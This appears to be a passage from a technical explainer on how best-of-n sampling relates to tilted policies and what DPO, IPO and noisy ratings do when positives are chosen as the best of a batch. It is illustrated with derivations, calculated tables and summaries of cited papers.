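The KL bound can be far too high for prompts with few possible answers. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as n increases. For the best of five, the true divergence is 0.55 nats and the bound is 0.81. Beirami and colleagues show that the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. For n = 5 and δ = 0.001, this is 0.04 nats, so the bound is accurate for most open-ended prompts.

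Data from real ratings are consistent with this. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, which covers collections of rated summaries, translations and stories, picking the better of two items gave a median divergence of 0.166 to 0.193 nats, depending on the collection. The theoretical maximum is 0.193. The few much lower values came from summaries where 85 to 89 per cent of items shared the top score.

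None of these figures depends on the size of the true rewards, so they can't show that the best of n matches a particular tilted policy. Two policies can be equally far from the base policy and still favour different responses.

### Gaussian rewards

Suppose the base policy's rewards for a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying this density by exp(r/λ) gives another Gaussian, with mean 1/λ and the same standard deviation. Best-of-n also raises the mean, but it narrows the distribution. The best of eight responses has an average reward of 1.42 and a standard deviation of 0.61.

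For each n, the table compares the best of n with the tilted policy that has the same average reward.

| n | Average reward | Standard deviation of the best of n | Matching λ | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.77 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

The match gets worse as n grows, even though λ can be adjusted. With λ fixed at 1, the distance would reach 0.45 at n = 16.

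The best of eight and the tilted policy with the same average reward differ in both tails. Under the tilted policy, 8 per cent of positives are worse than the base policy's average response, compared with 0.4 per cent for the best of eight. At the top, 6 per cent of the tilted policy's responses have a reward above 3, compared with 1 per cent for the best of eight. The tilted policy can give a lot of weight to responses that the base policy almost never writes, while best-of-n can select such a response only if it appears in the batch. The best of eight has a narrower reward distribution but a higher KL divergence from the base policy, at 1.20 nats compared with 1.01 for the tilted policy.

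Prompts also differ in how much their responses vary in quality. If the standard deviation of quality is σ, the best of eight raises the average by 1.42σ, whereas the tilted policy raises it by σ²/λ. The two improvements are equal when λ is 0.35 for a prompt with σ = 0.5 and 1.40 for one with σ = 2. Best-of-n therefore selects more strongly than a tilted policy with the same λ for all prompts when responses are nearly equal in quality, and less strongly when they differ a lot.

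### Pass/fail rewards

When a response either passes or fails, as on a mathematics problem with a known answer, the reward is 1 or 0 and many responses tie. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it raises the total probability of the passing responses without changing their relative probabilities. Tilting does the same, so the best of n is exactly a tilted policy for some λ.

If the base policy passes with probability p, the best of n passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3 and n = 4, this is 76 per cent. The odds of passing rise from 0.43 to 3.16, a factor of 7.4. Tilting multiplies the odds by e^(1/λ), so it gives the same pass rate when λ is 0.50.

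The problem is that λ changes with the difficulty of the prompt.

| Base policy's pass rate | Best of four | Matching λ | Tilted policy at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 0.64 | 45% |
| 30% | 76% | 0.50 | 76% |
| 50% | 94% | 0.37 | 88% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.14 | 98.5% |

Best-of-four multiplies the odds of passing by slightly more than four when the model almost never passes, and by more than a thousand when it passes 90 per cent of the time. A tilted policy with the same λ for every prompt multiplies them by the same factor whatever the pass rate. The distance between the two policies is still modest here, because it is just the difference between their pass rates, which is at most 0.11 in the table. Best-of-n is therefore a fairly good substitute in this case, and falls short mainly on hard prompts.

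### Three responses with uneven rewards

The match can also be poor when there are only a few possible responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three responses, which have base probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The first two are almost equally good, and the third is much better but rare. At λ = 0.5, the probabilities are as follows.

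| Distribution | Reward 0.016 | Reward 0.164 | Reward 0.820 | Distance from the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted policy | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Base policy | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Best of 5 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Best of 10 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The best of two is slightly closer to the tilted policy than the base policy is, but taking more samples makes the match much worse. Much of the mismatch comes from the middle response. Its reward is only 0.148 higher than that of the worst response, so tilting multiplies its odds relative to that response by 1.3. Best-of-ten multiplies them by 36, because it depends only on which reward is higher, not on the size of the difference.

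A different λ doesn't solve this. λ would have to be 0.04 to match the best of ten's odds between the two weaker responses, but 0.60 to match its odds between the two better ones. The closest tilted policy is still 0.36 away. The two kinds of distribution become close again only with many more samples, because the best of n and a tilted policy with a very low λ then both choose the best response nearly every time. In the paper's plot of reward against KL divergence, best-of-n stays clearly below the optimal curve until n is about 50.

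### Softer ways of choosing

The mismatch comes from the last step of the procedure, so a developer can reduce it without sampling more responses. Soft best of n draws the positive from the batch with the softmax probabilities. For rewards between 0 and 1, a theorem in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the KL divergence between the tilted policy and this procedure by

sinh²(1/(2λ)) / n

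At λ = 0.5 the bound is 1.4/n, but at λ = 0.1 it is about 5,500/n. The bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats only if λ is at least about 0.76 with five samples, or 0.47 with sixteen. With a lower λ, the tilted policy may depend on responses that are too rare to appear in a small batch.

The paper also states that this 1/n rate is the best possible in general, based on a lower bound of order 1/√n for the total variation distance. An exact calculation for two equally likely responses one unit apart contradicts this claim. At λ = 1, the distance is 0.041 for five samples and 0.019 for ten, so it roughly halves when n doubles. The total variation distance is then of order 1/n and the KL divergence of order 1/n². The upper bound is still valid but loose.

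Unlike ordinary best-of-n, soft best of n also can't end up further from the base policy than the tilted policy is. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proved this for KL divergence in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, for any n and even if rewards have no upper limit. With Gaussian rewards and λ = 1, the tilted policy is 0.5 nats from the base policy. Soft best of n stays within that distance, while ordinary best-of-n exceeds it at n = 4.

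Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026), in *ExpBoN*, replaced the judge's Gumbel noise with exponential noise. Their method adds an independent draw Eᵢ from an exponential distribution with mean 1 to each rᵢ/λ and keeps the response with the highest total. The reason this works is a property of the exponential distribution. For any threshold t at or above r_max/λ, where r_max is the highest possible reward,

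P(rᵢ/λ + Eᵢ > t) = e^(rᵢ/λ) · e^(−t)

The chance of exceeding the threshold is exactly proportional to e^(rᵢ/λ), which is the weight in the tilted policy. If at least one response in the batch has a total above r_max/λ, the winner is therefore an exact draw from the tilted policy. The probability that none does is ρⁿ, where

ρ = 1 − E[exp((r − r_max)/λ)]

and the average is over the base policy. The total variation distance from the tilted policy is at most ρⁿ, so it shrinks geometrically, by at least a constant factor for each added sample in the bound.

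In the example with three responses, ρ is 0.746 and ρ¹⁰ is 0.05. Liu and colleagues report a KL divergence from the tilted policy of 0.0004 for their method at n = 10 and 0.006 for soft best of n. Their figures imply total variation distances of about 0.01 and 0.04, compared with 0.53 for ordinary best-of-ten on the same batches.

The geometric rate can still be slow. If rewards run from 0 to 1, nearly all responses have a reward of 0.5, and λ = 0.1, then ρ is about 0.993 and it takes more than 400 samples to bring ρⁿ down to 0.05. If rewards have no maximum, as in the Gaussian case, the guarantee doesn't apply.

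Both softer rules also need more informative ratings. A knockout tournament finds only the best response, so it can't provide the reward differences that a softmax needs. A developer also has to choose λ, which is hard when an AI judge's grades have no fixed conversion to units of true reward.

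## What does a model learn when its positives are the best of n?

A model trained on comparisons learns from how often each response appears as a positive relative to how often it appears as a negative. The result therefore depends on where the negatives come from. If they are fresh samples from the base policy, best-of-n positives lead to a definite policy, usually one much more selective than best-of-n sampling. If both responses come from the same batch, as in the usual recipe, and the ratings are exact, the DPO loss has no finite optimum.

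### Negatives drawn independently

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose positives come from a distribution p⁺ and negatives, independently, from p⁻. Among the training pairs that contain two given responses y and y′, the odds that y is the positive are

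[p⁺(y)/p⁻(y)] / [p⁺(y′)/p⁻(y′)]

The Bradley–Terry model sets the logarithm of these odds equal to the difference between two rewards. It therefore fits such data exactly, and the reward it learns is log(p⁺/p⁻) plus a constant.

In their later paper on best-of-n data, Pukdee and colleagues put the best-of-n distribution in place of p⁺ and the base policy in place of p⁻. If no single response has a noticeable probability, the learned reward is

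r̂(x, y) = log(π_n/π_ref) = (n − 1) log F(y) + constant

The learned reward rises with F, so it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this also holds when there are only a few possible responses, provided no two have the same reward. The learned reward does not preserve the size of the differences between true rewards, because F contains only ranks.

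The earlier example with four equally likely responses shows how the spacing changes. The table gives the calculated rewards that a Bradley–Terry model would learn from unlimited data, with the worst response set to zero.

| True reward | Top-choice positives (λ = 1), random negatives | Best of four, random negatives | Best of four, worst of a separate four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
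| 1 | 2 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-choice positives reproduce the equal steps between the true rewards. Best-of-four positives with random negatives make the bottom step almost three times as large as the top one. If the best response had a true reward of 20 instead of 2, neither best-of-four column would change.

### The best of 8 becomes the best of 71

DPO turns these learned differences into a policy. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, express the optimum without any reward:

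π_θ(y)/π_θ(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] · (odds that y is preferred to y′ in the data)^(1/β)

With best-of-n positives and independent negatives from the base policy, the odds in the data are (F(y)/F(y′))^(n−1). Raising them to the power 1/β gives

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · F(y)^((n−1)/β)

This has the same form as the best-of-n distribution, but with a different exponent. The trained policy is the best of m, where

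m = 1 + (n − 1)/β

This calculation assumes exact ratings, continuous rewards, unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. For n = 8 and β = 0.1, m is 71.

| n in the data | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 101 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 31 | 301 |
| 8 | 8 | 15 | 71 | 701 |
| 16 | 16 | 31 | 151 | 1,501 |

The best of 71 responses beats a base-policy response 98.6 per cent of the time, versus 89 per cent for the best of 8. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 3.3 nats versus 1.2, and it keeps about 3 per cent of the base policy's variety versus 23 per cent. A developer who chose β = 0.1 to keep the model close to the base policy might not expect so large a change.

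In DPO, the target depends on β as well as n, and the trained policy equals the best-of-n distribution only when β = 1. Other objectives aim for that distribution directly, so their target depends on n alone. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* points out that ordinary fine-tuning on the positives alone has the best-of-n distribution as its optimum. Sessa and colleagues instead train the model to match this distribution while it generates new responses.

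### The same training with top-choice positives

As derived earlier, DPO with top-choice positives and independent negatives yields the tilted policy at temperature λβ. Using best-of-n positives instead can shift the result in either direction, depending on how far apart the true rewards are.

If two equally likely responses have rewards 0.1 apart, with λ = 1 and β = 0.1, DPO on top-choice positives gives the better one odds of 2.7 to one, a mild preference in keeping with the small difference in reward. With the best of five as positives, the odds in the data are 31 to one, and DPO raises them to the tenth power. The trained model then almost never writes the worse response, even though its reward is only 0.1 lower.

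Gaussian rewards give the opposite result. The tilted policy with the same average reward as the best of eight has λ = 0.70. With β = 0.1, training on draws from it would lead to a tilted policy with λ = 0.07, whose average reward is 14 standard deviations above the base policy's. Training on best-of-eight responses would instead lead to the best of 71, whose average is only about 2.4 standard deviations above, because the learned reward is then a log quantile, which barely rises near the top. No real base policy has a Gaussian tail that reaches 14 standard deviations, so that figure isn't a forecast, but the comparison shows that best-of-n positives can restrain a model as well as push it too far.

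For example, relative to the base policy, best-of-71 sampling makes a response at the 99.9th percentile 1.9 times as likely as one at the 99th, while the tilted policy at 0.07 makes it about 50,000 times as likely.

### Worst-of-n negatives

If the negative is the lowest-rated response from a separate batch of n, the two samples are still independent and Pukdee and colleagues again have an exact formula. For continuous rewards, the learned reward is

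r̂(x, y) = (n − 1) log[F(y)/(1 − F(y))] + constant

This also preserves the order, but it has no upper bound, because 1 − F approaches zero for the best responses. DPO then weights the base policy by [F/(1 − F)]^((n−1)/β). These weights have an infinite total whenever (n − 1)/β is at least 1, which includes every n of two or more when β is at most 1. The model then has no proper distribution to converge to, and training moves probability towards the best responses without limit. With a finite number of responses an optimum exists, but at the usual settings nearly all its probability is on the single best one. The best-of-m formula therefore applies only to negatives drawn at random.

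### Both responses from the same batch

In a same-batch pair with exact ratings, the positive is always the better of the two responses. If the same pair appears more than once in the data, the same response is the positive each time.

When the negative is instead sampled independently from the base policy, it beats the best of eight on true reward one time in nine, but is still used as the negative. These reversed pairs keep the learned gaps finite, because a model that made the gap between two responses too large would incur a high loss when their order was reversed.

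Without reversed pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss on a comparison is −log σ(g), where g is the learned gap. The loss falls from 0.31 at g = 1 to 0.007 at g = 5 and 0.00005 at g = 10, and it never reaches a minimum. Pukdee and colleagues show that training on same-batch pairs therefore amounts to making the gap between the better and the worse response as large as possible. The data don't limit the gap, so the result of training depends on what limits the model. Rating errors would reverse some pairs and make the gaps finite again.

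Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that if one response always beats another, the optimal policy under DPO never produces the loser, however strong the KL penalty is meant to be. The winner's odds in the data are infinite, and they remain infinite when raised to the power 1/β, for every penalty strength β. In their test with three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, all consistent with a single order, DPO moved towards giving the winner a probability of one at every penalty strength they tried. In a second test, a response that had never won ended up with a probability near zero, again at every strength.

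The same researchers suggest why a separate reward model may be safer in practice. Developers regularise reward models, which keeps the learned rewards finite even when every comparison favours the same response. Reinforcement learning then balances a finite reward against the KL penalty. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

A real DPO run still stops after a finite number of steps. If training could adjust the gap g for one pair directly, with a constant step size, g would grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Ten times as much training would add about 2.3 to g, which at β = 0.1 is 23 nats in the difference between the two log-ratios. How far the policy moves then depends on early stopping, the learning rate and the overlap between different prompts. The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and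 Ranganath, 2025) shows that a lower DPO loss doesn't have to mean a higher win rate. The loss covers a fixed set of pairs, while the win rate depends on what the model writes.

### A fixed target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation, or IPO, for preferences that are certain or nearly certain. They trace the problem to the log-odds that DPO uses. A rise in the probability of winning from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds as much to the log-odds as a rise from 50 to 91 per cent. IPO maximises the probability of winning itself, which cannot exceed one, minus τ times the KL divergence. Its loss on a pair is

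loss = (h − 1/(2τ))², where h = log[π_θ(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log[π_θ(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The loss rises again if h goes past the target. With two equally likely responses, one of which always wins, the trained model writes the winner with probability σ(1/(2τ)). That is 62 per cent at τ = 1 and 99.3 per cent at τ = 0.1, so the penalty keeps the probability below 1 even though the preference is certain.

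For ordinary pairs (n = 2) with exact ratings, a response's probability of beating a random response is its quantile F. IPO's optimum is then the base policy reweighted by exp(F/τ). This exponential weighting gives the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence. At τ = 0.1, the calculated win rate is 90 per cent and the divergence is 1.30 nats, almost the same as for the best of nine. DPO has no finite optimum on the same pairs.

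For larger batches, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* derives a target from the best-of-n distribution. If the model already were the best of n, the average of h over pairs of best and worst responses would be

(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this is 18.1 nats, which corresponds to τ = 0.028. The paper uses the value as the target in the IPO loss so that the trained policy matches the best-of-n policy. The match is only approximate because individual pairs differ from the average. For n = 2, the policy that minimises the loss weights responses by exp(2F), while the best-of-two policy weights them by 2F. The calculated total variation distance between the two policies is 0.06.

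A single target also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that it strengthens the training signal for pairs with a small true difference and weakens it for pairs with a large one. IPO therefore limits the gaps without recovering their true sizes. The target can also be too small to change which response the model prefers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the base policy favours the negative by more than 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. If the negative's log-probability starts 8 nats above the positive's, it is still 3 nats above when the loss on that pair reaches zero, which makes the negative about 20 times more likely.

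### How much the shared batch matters

Pairing the best of n responses with a random other response from the same batch becomes more like pairing it with an independent response as n grows. With continuous rewards, the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.33 for n = 2 and 0.11 for n = 8. Pukdee and colleagues use this similarity to prove two convergence theorems for models whose rewards lie between −B and B for some limit B.

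Both theorems compare the best fit to same-batch pairs with the best fit to independent pairs. They bound the average squared difference between the gaps that the two fits assign to a training pair. If the negative is chosen at random, this average is at most a constant divided by n − 1. If the negative is the worst response, it is at most a constant times ρⁿ, with ρ below one, so the bound shrinks geometrically as n grows.

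The proof for a random negative first bounds the difference between the two kinds of data. Because rewards are bounded, a small change in the data changes the loss only a little. The curvature of the loss then ensures that two models with nearly the same loss learn nearly the same gaps. For worst negatives, the argument is that a large batch almost certainly contains both the best and the worst possible response, so both kinds of data consist almost entirely of that one pair.

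The geometric rate can be very slow for open-ended prompts. ρ is at least one minus the probability of the best or worst possible response, whichever is rarer. If that probability is 0.001, ρ¹⁶ is still at least 0.98, and ρⁿ does not reach 0.05 until n is about 3,000 or more. With continuous rewards there is no single best response, and the calculated distance between the two kinds of data falls only as about 0.27/n, though it is still smaller than the distance for random negatives.

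The constants are also large. With rewards limited to between −5 and 5, the constant in the proof for random negatives is over a million, while the quantity it bounds can never exceed 400. The theorems therefore establish what happens for very large n, but give no useful guarantee for the best of four or sixteen. They also require the limit on rewards, because without it the gaps learned from same-batch pairs are infinite at every n.

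### Larger gaps, fewer kinds of comparison

Even if the learned rewards have the right order in theory, a model trained on limited data can get the order wrong. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that affect how often this happens, margin and connectivity. The margin is the gap in target reward between two responses, and a larger margin leaves more room for error before the order flips. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs determine the reward gaps in the test pairs. It is low if two reward functions can match on nearly all the training pairs and still differ on the test pairs.

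With best-of-n positives, n affects both the margins the model learns and the comparisons in its training data. If negatives are random, each added sample increases the margin between two responses by log(F/F′), where F and F′ are the responses' percentiles under the base policy. The margin between responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles is 0.4 at n = 2, 2.8 at n = 8 and 6.1 at n = 16. But comparisons among mediocre responses become rare as n grows. The positive is below the base policy's median 25 per cent of the time at n = 2, 0.4 per cent at n = 8 and 0.002 per cent at n = 16.

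Pukdee and colleagues treat responses as points and comparisons as lines between them. As n grows, random negatives produce a star with the best response at the centre, while worst negatives leave a single line between the best and the worst. Their upper bound on connectivity for random negatives contains a term that doesn't shrink with n, although they describe the connectivity as exponentially small in n. Every response in the star also still has a link to the centre. The decline is therefore much more serious for worst negatives, where the responses between the best and the worst are eventually not compared at all.

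In the bound on ranking accuracy, the loss from limited data is proportional to 1/(n² × connectivity). Raising n therefore reduces this loss as long as connectivity falls more slowly than 1/n². With enough data, the loss is already small, so raising n does little to improve the bound.

A comparison of real datasets in the first paper by Pukdee and colleagues suggests that connectivity and margin size both matter. They trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested it on one of them, UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions and responses. SHP had the highest connectivity to the test set but the smallest margins, and training on it gave 78.4 per cent accuracy. UltraFeedback's own training data had lower connectivity but the largest margins, and gave 82.2 per cent. The two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had larger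 margins than SHP but much lower connectivity, and gave 74.0 and 74.8 per cent.

### Experiments on the choice of n

Pukdee and colleagues tested the trade-off by training reward models and measuring how often the models ranked two responses correctly. They didn't train policies on the data, so their experiments test the order of the learned rewards, not the best-of-m formula.

Their synthetic test had 16 items, and a small neural network supplied the true rewards. They drew negatives independently and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. With few training pairs, a larger n gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upwards, n = 2 matched or beat larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 per cent ahead of n = 8.

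For the test on real text, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, rated them. The same reward model supplied the correct answers, so the ratings were exact by construction. The researchers trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, with three random seeds. A larger n again helped when there were few pairs, but the advantage faded as the number of pairs grew, and this time n = 2 caught up without overtaking. Using the worst response as the negative worked better than using a random one in small datasets and about equally well in large ones. Three other base models showed the same broad pattern, with more variation when data were scarce.

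In one comparison, 2,048 pairs with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with n = 2, but required 32,768 responses rather than 16,384. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a large n is best when preference labels are scarce and a small n when they are easy to get. This counts choosing the best of sixteen as one label. Finding the best of n by knockout takes n − 1 pairwise comparisons, or fifteen when n = 16. They give the number as log₂ n, or four, which is the number of rounds. Counted by pairwise comparisons, the n = 16 option takes 30,720 and the n = 2 option 8,192, so n = 2 needs fewer comparisons as well as fewer responses. A large n saves labelling effort only if a judge can pick the best of a batch almost as easily as the better of two, which Pukdee and colleagues suggest may be true of images.

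A developer can also enlarge the margin between two responses by raising the share of base-policy responses that fall between them in quality. To test this, Pukdee and colleagues made responses from a chosen band of ratings more or less common before selecting the best of four, and trained on 512 pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, extra low-rated responses improved results most, and extra high-rated ones made them substantially worse. This fits their prediction that a safety model needs mediocre responses between the harmful and the acceptable ones.

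The results for mathematics are harder to interpret. The researchers had recommended a base distribution with many nearly correct solutions, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose when they made medium-rated responses less common. They attribute this to the high quality of the original responses, whose ratings clustered around 25. In the test, correct answers averaged 25 and incorrect ones about 15, so responses rated medium within the batch were too good to fall between the two groups. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and it means a developer has to know where the test responses fall on the rating scale before deciding which samples to add.

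## What does random noise in the ratings do?

Random noise in the ratings can bring the best of n closer to the positive sample in the theory, because the theory's judge also chooses partly at random. With Gumbel noise of the right scale, the top-rated response is an exact draw from the softmax over its batch. However, noise also lowers the average true reward of the positives, and in some pairs the positive has a lower true reward than the negative.

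Noise here means rating errors that are independent across responses and have the same average for every response. If a judge could rate a response many times with a fresh error each time, the average rating would approach the true reward plus a constant. Systematic errors, such as overrating long answers, don't average out this way.

### Gumbel noise turns the maximum into a softmax

Suppose that each rating is sᵢ = rᵢ + λgᵢ, where the errors gᵢ are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution. This is the random utility model again, with the randomness in the rating instead of the judge's taste. The earlier proof therefore applies, and response i gets the top rating with the softmax probability at choice temperature λ:

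P(i) = aᵢ / Σₖ aₖ, where aᵢ = exp(rᵢ/λ) and the sum covers the whole batch

Liu and colleagues use the same equivalence in the other direction. In their method, a developer deliberately adds Gumbel noise to the ratings to get soft best of n. If the ratings already contain such noise, picking the highest-rated response is already soft best of n, so the developer doesn't need to add any.

In the earlier example with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, if a batch contains each response once, best-of-n with exact ratings is 0.36 away from the judge's pick at λ = 1. Gumbel noise of scale 1 in the ratings reduces this distance to zero. Averaged over batches, the positives still differ slightly from the tilted policy, but the difference disappears as n grows.

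This takes a lot of noise. Gumbel noise of scale λ has a standard deviation of 1.28λ, so if true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the target is λ = 1, noise has to make up 62 per cent of the variance in the ratings. The developer also doesn't choose the scale of the noise. At a noise scale of 3, the best of the four responses gets the top rating only 38 per cent of the time, and the worst gets it 14 per cent of the time.

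### Pairs from the same batch

Gumbel noise also solves the problem of unbounded gaps in same-batch pairs. Suppose the positive is the top-rated response and the negative is a random one of the other n − 1. The pair with i as the positive and j as the negative then has probability P(i)/(n − 1), and the reversed pair has probability P(j)/(n − 1). The odds are

P(i)/P(j) = exp((rᵢ − rⱼ)/λ)

Both n and the other responses in the batch cancel, so every batch that contains i and j gives the same odds, and the whole dataset follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With enough data, DPO learns the reward r/λ and reaches the tilted policy with temperature λβ. Changing n only affects which comparisons appear in the data, so the best of four and the best of sixteen lead to the same policy.

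Doubling the noise halves the learned gaps, and halving β would restore the same final policy. However, for two responses of similar quality, estimating the halved gap with the same relative precision takes about four times as many pairs.

The result assumes a new random error each time two responses are compared. In a real dataset, most responses appear once and get one rating. The errors can average out only across similar responses to similar prompts, so the model has to learn what those responses have in common instead of memorising individual pairs.

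A lowest-rated negative breaks the exact match. With three responses, i is first and j last only if the third response, k, comes second. The odds between the two orders are

(aᵢ/aⱼ) · (aₖ + aᵢ)/(aₖ + aⱼ)

The second factor is above 1 whenever i is better than j, so these pairs overstate the gap. If all three responses are in every batch, with rewards 1, 0 and −1 and λ = 1, the learned gap is 1.81 between the top two and 1.19 between the bottom two, when both should be 1. The learned gap is nearly double the true one if the third response, k, is much worse than the other two, and nearly right if k is much better.

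### The cost in true reward

Rating errors may not follow a Gumbel distribution. The other standard assumption is Gaussian errors, which for pairs give the probit model that Benavoli and Azzimonti describe. If rewards and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the log-odds that the better response is rated higher are 1.15, 2.46 and 4.06 for responses whose rewards differ by 1, 2 and 3. The Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds to rise in equal steps, so with Gaussian errors it is a fair approximation for two responses but no longer exact.

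The table gives calculated values for the best of eight when the rewards are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Best of 8 | Exact ratings | Gaussian noise with the same variance as the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| Standard deviation of true reward | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Average rating | 1.42 | 2.01 |
| Share worse than the base policy's average response | 0.4% | 11% |
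| Distance from the tilted policy with the same average reward | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Noise lowers the average reward of the best of eight by 0.41, which is 29 per cent of the improvement over the base policy. It also brings the positives much closer to a tilted policy. The tilted policy with an average reward of 1.01 has λ = 0.99, and 16 per cent of its responses are worse than the base policy's average. The noisy best of eight contains about the same share of these mediocre responses. The noise therefore does much less harm to a developer who wants the positive samples that the DPO derivation calls for than to one who wants the best possible answers.

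The shape of the noise matters more as n grows. With Gaussian noise, the average true reward keeps rising with n but is always 29 per cent lower than with exact ratings. Gumbel noise with the same standard deviation has λ = 0.78, and the average true reward never exceeds 1.28, the average for the tilted policy at that temperature. With Gaussian noise, it passes 1.28 at n = 18. Very high errors are more common with Gumbel noise than with Gaussian noise, so as n grows, the top rating increasingly reflects a large positive error.

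### The winner's curse

In the noisy case, the best of eight responses has an average rating of 2.01 but an average true reward of only 1.01. Picking the highest-rated response favours those with positive errors, so the winner's rating is too high on average, even though the errors average zero across the whole batch. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Half the variance in ratings here is noise, so on average only half of the winner's lead over the base policy's average reflects higher true reward.

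In experiments that compare several treatments, researchers face the same problem when they report the result of the best one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates several quantities that are easy to confuse. For the best of eight they are:

- The winner's rating exceeds its own true reward by 1.01.
- The winner's rating exceeds the true reward of the best response in the batch by 0.59.
- The true reward of the best response exceeds that of the winner by 0.42, which is the regret.

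Regret depends only on which response the judge selects, and DPO ignores the size of the ratings, so an inflated rating does no harm by itself. Inflation matters when a developer applies a quality threshold, because random error lifts some responses above it. The LLM-jp-4 recipe, for example, requires the top grade to be above 6. Noise also inflates the gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a batch, which averages 4.03 in this example, twice the true gap.

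A second, independent rating of the winner has no such bias, because the selection didn't depend on it. Shrinking every rating towards the average also removes the inflation, but if all ratings are equally noisy, their order stays the same and the selection doesn't improve.

### The true best, or a pair the right way round

In the same Gaussian example, the top-rated of eight responses is the true best in only about 46 per cent of batches. This is less of a problem for preference optimisation than it sounds, because a pair is correctly ordered as long as the positive is better than its negative.

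| How the pair is formed | Share of pairs that are reversed |
|---|---|
| Better-rated of two responses | 25% |
| Top-rated of 8 and a random other response | 17% |
| Top-rated and lowest-rated of 8 | 4% |

The last figure is low because the gap between the highest and lowest ratings is usually so large that errors rarely account for all of it. The judge can miss the best response in most batches and still put 96 per cent of these pairs in the right order.

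Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, used best-versus-worst pairs for this reason, to train reward models rather than policies. They prove that if a judge's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, such a pair has the right order with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the batch becomes very large. For ε = 0.1, the bound is 80 per cent. The proof requires a pair whose true preference is nearly certain. The judge gives that pair a probability of at least 1 − ε, so it gives the pair it selects a probability at least as high. That estimate can also be wrong by ε, which lowers the bound to 1 − 2ε. The theorem doesn't give a bound for a particular n. The Gaussian calculation gives a result for each n but assumes the shape of the noise.

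More accurate labels don't necessarily give more accurate rewards. With Gumbel noise, choosing the negative at random reverses more pairs than choosing the lowest-rated response, but it gives the correct reward gaps. In DPO at a fixed β, the size of the learned gaps determines how far the policy moves. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, which is true for picking the best of n but not in this setting.

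### How accurate are reward models?

The calculations so far assume a level of noise, but measurements of reward models suggest that the real level varies greatly by task. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models in six domains. In five of them, the model has to find the one correct response among four, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The sixth tests whether the model treats equally good answers alike. An 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the best overall score, 84.1. It scored 98 per cent at spotting off-topic answers and 97 per cent on safety, but 85 per cent on factual accuracy, 78 per cent on mathematics and 66 per cent on precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter.

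These figures show how often a model picks the best of four responses, which is harder than picking the better of two. If the three wrong answers are equally bad and the noise is Gumbel, 66 per cent accuracy with four responses corresponds to 86 per cent with two, and 85 per cent corresponds to 94 per cent. The benchmark also compares correct with incorrect responses, drawn from 20 different models. Candidates from a single base policy often differ less, which makes errors more likely.

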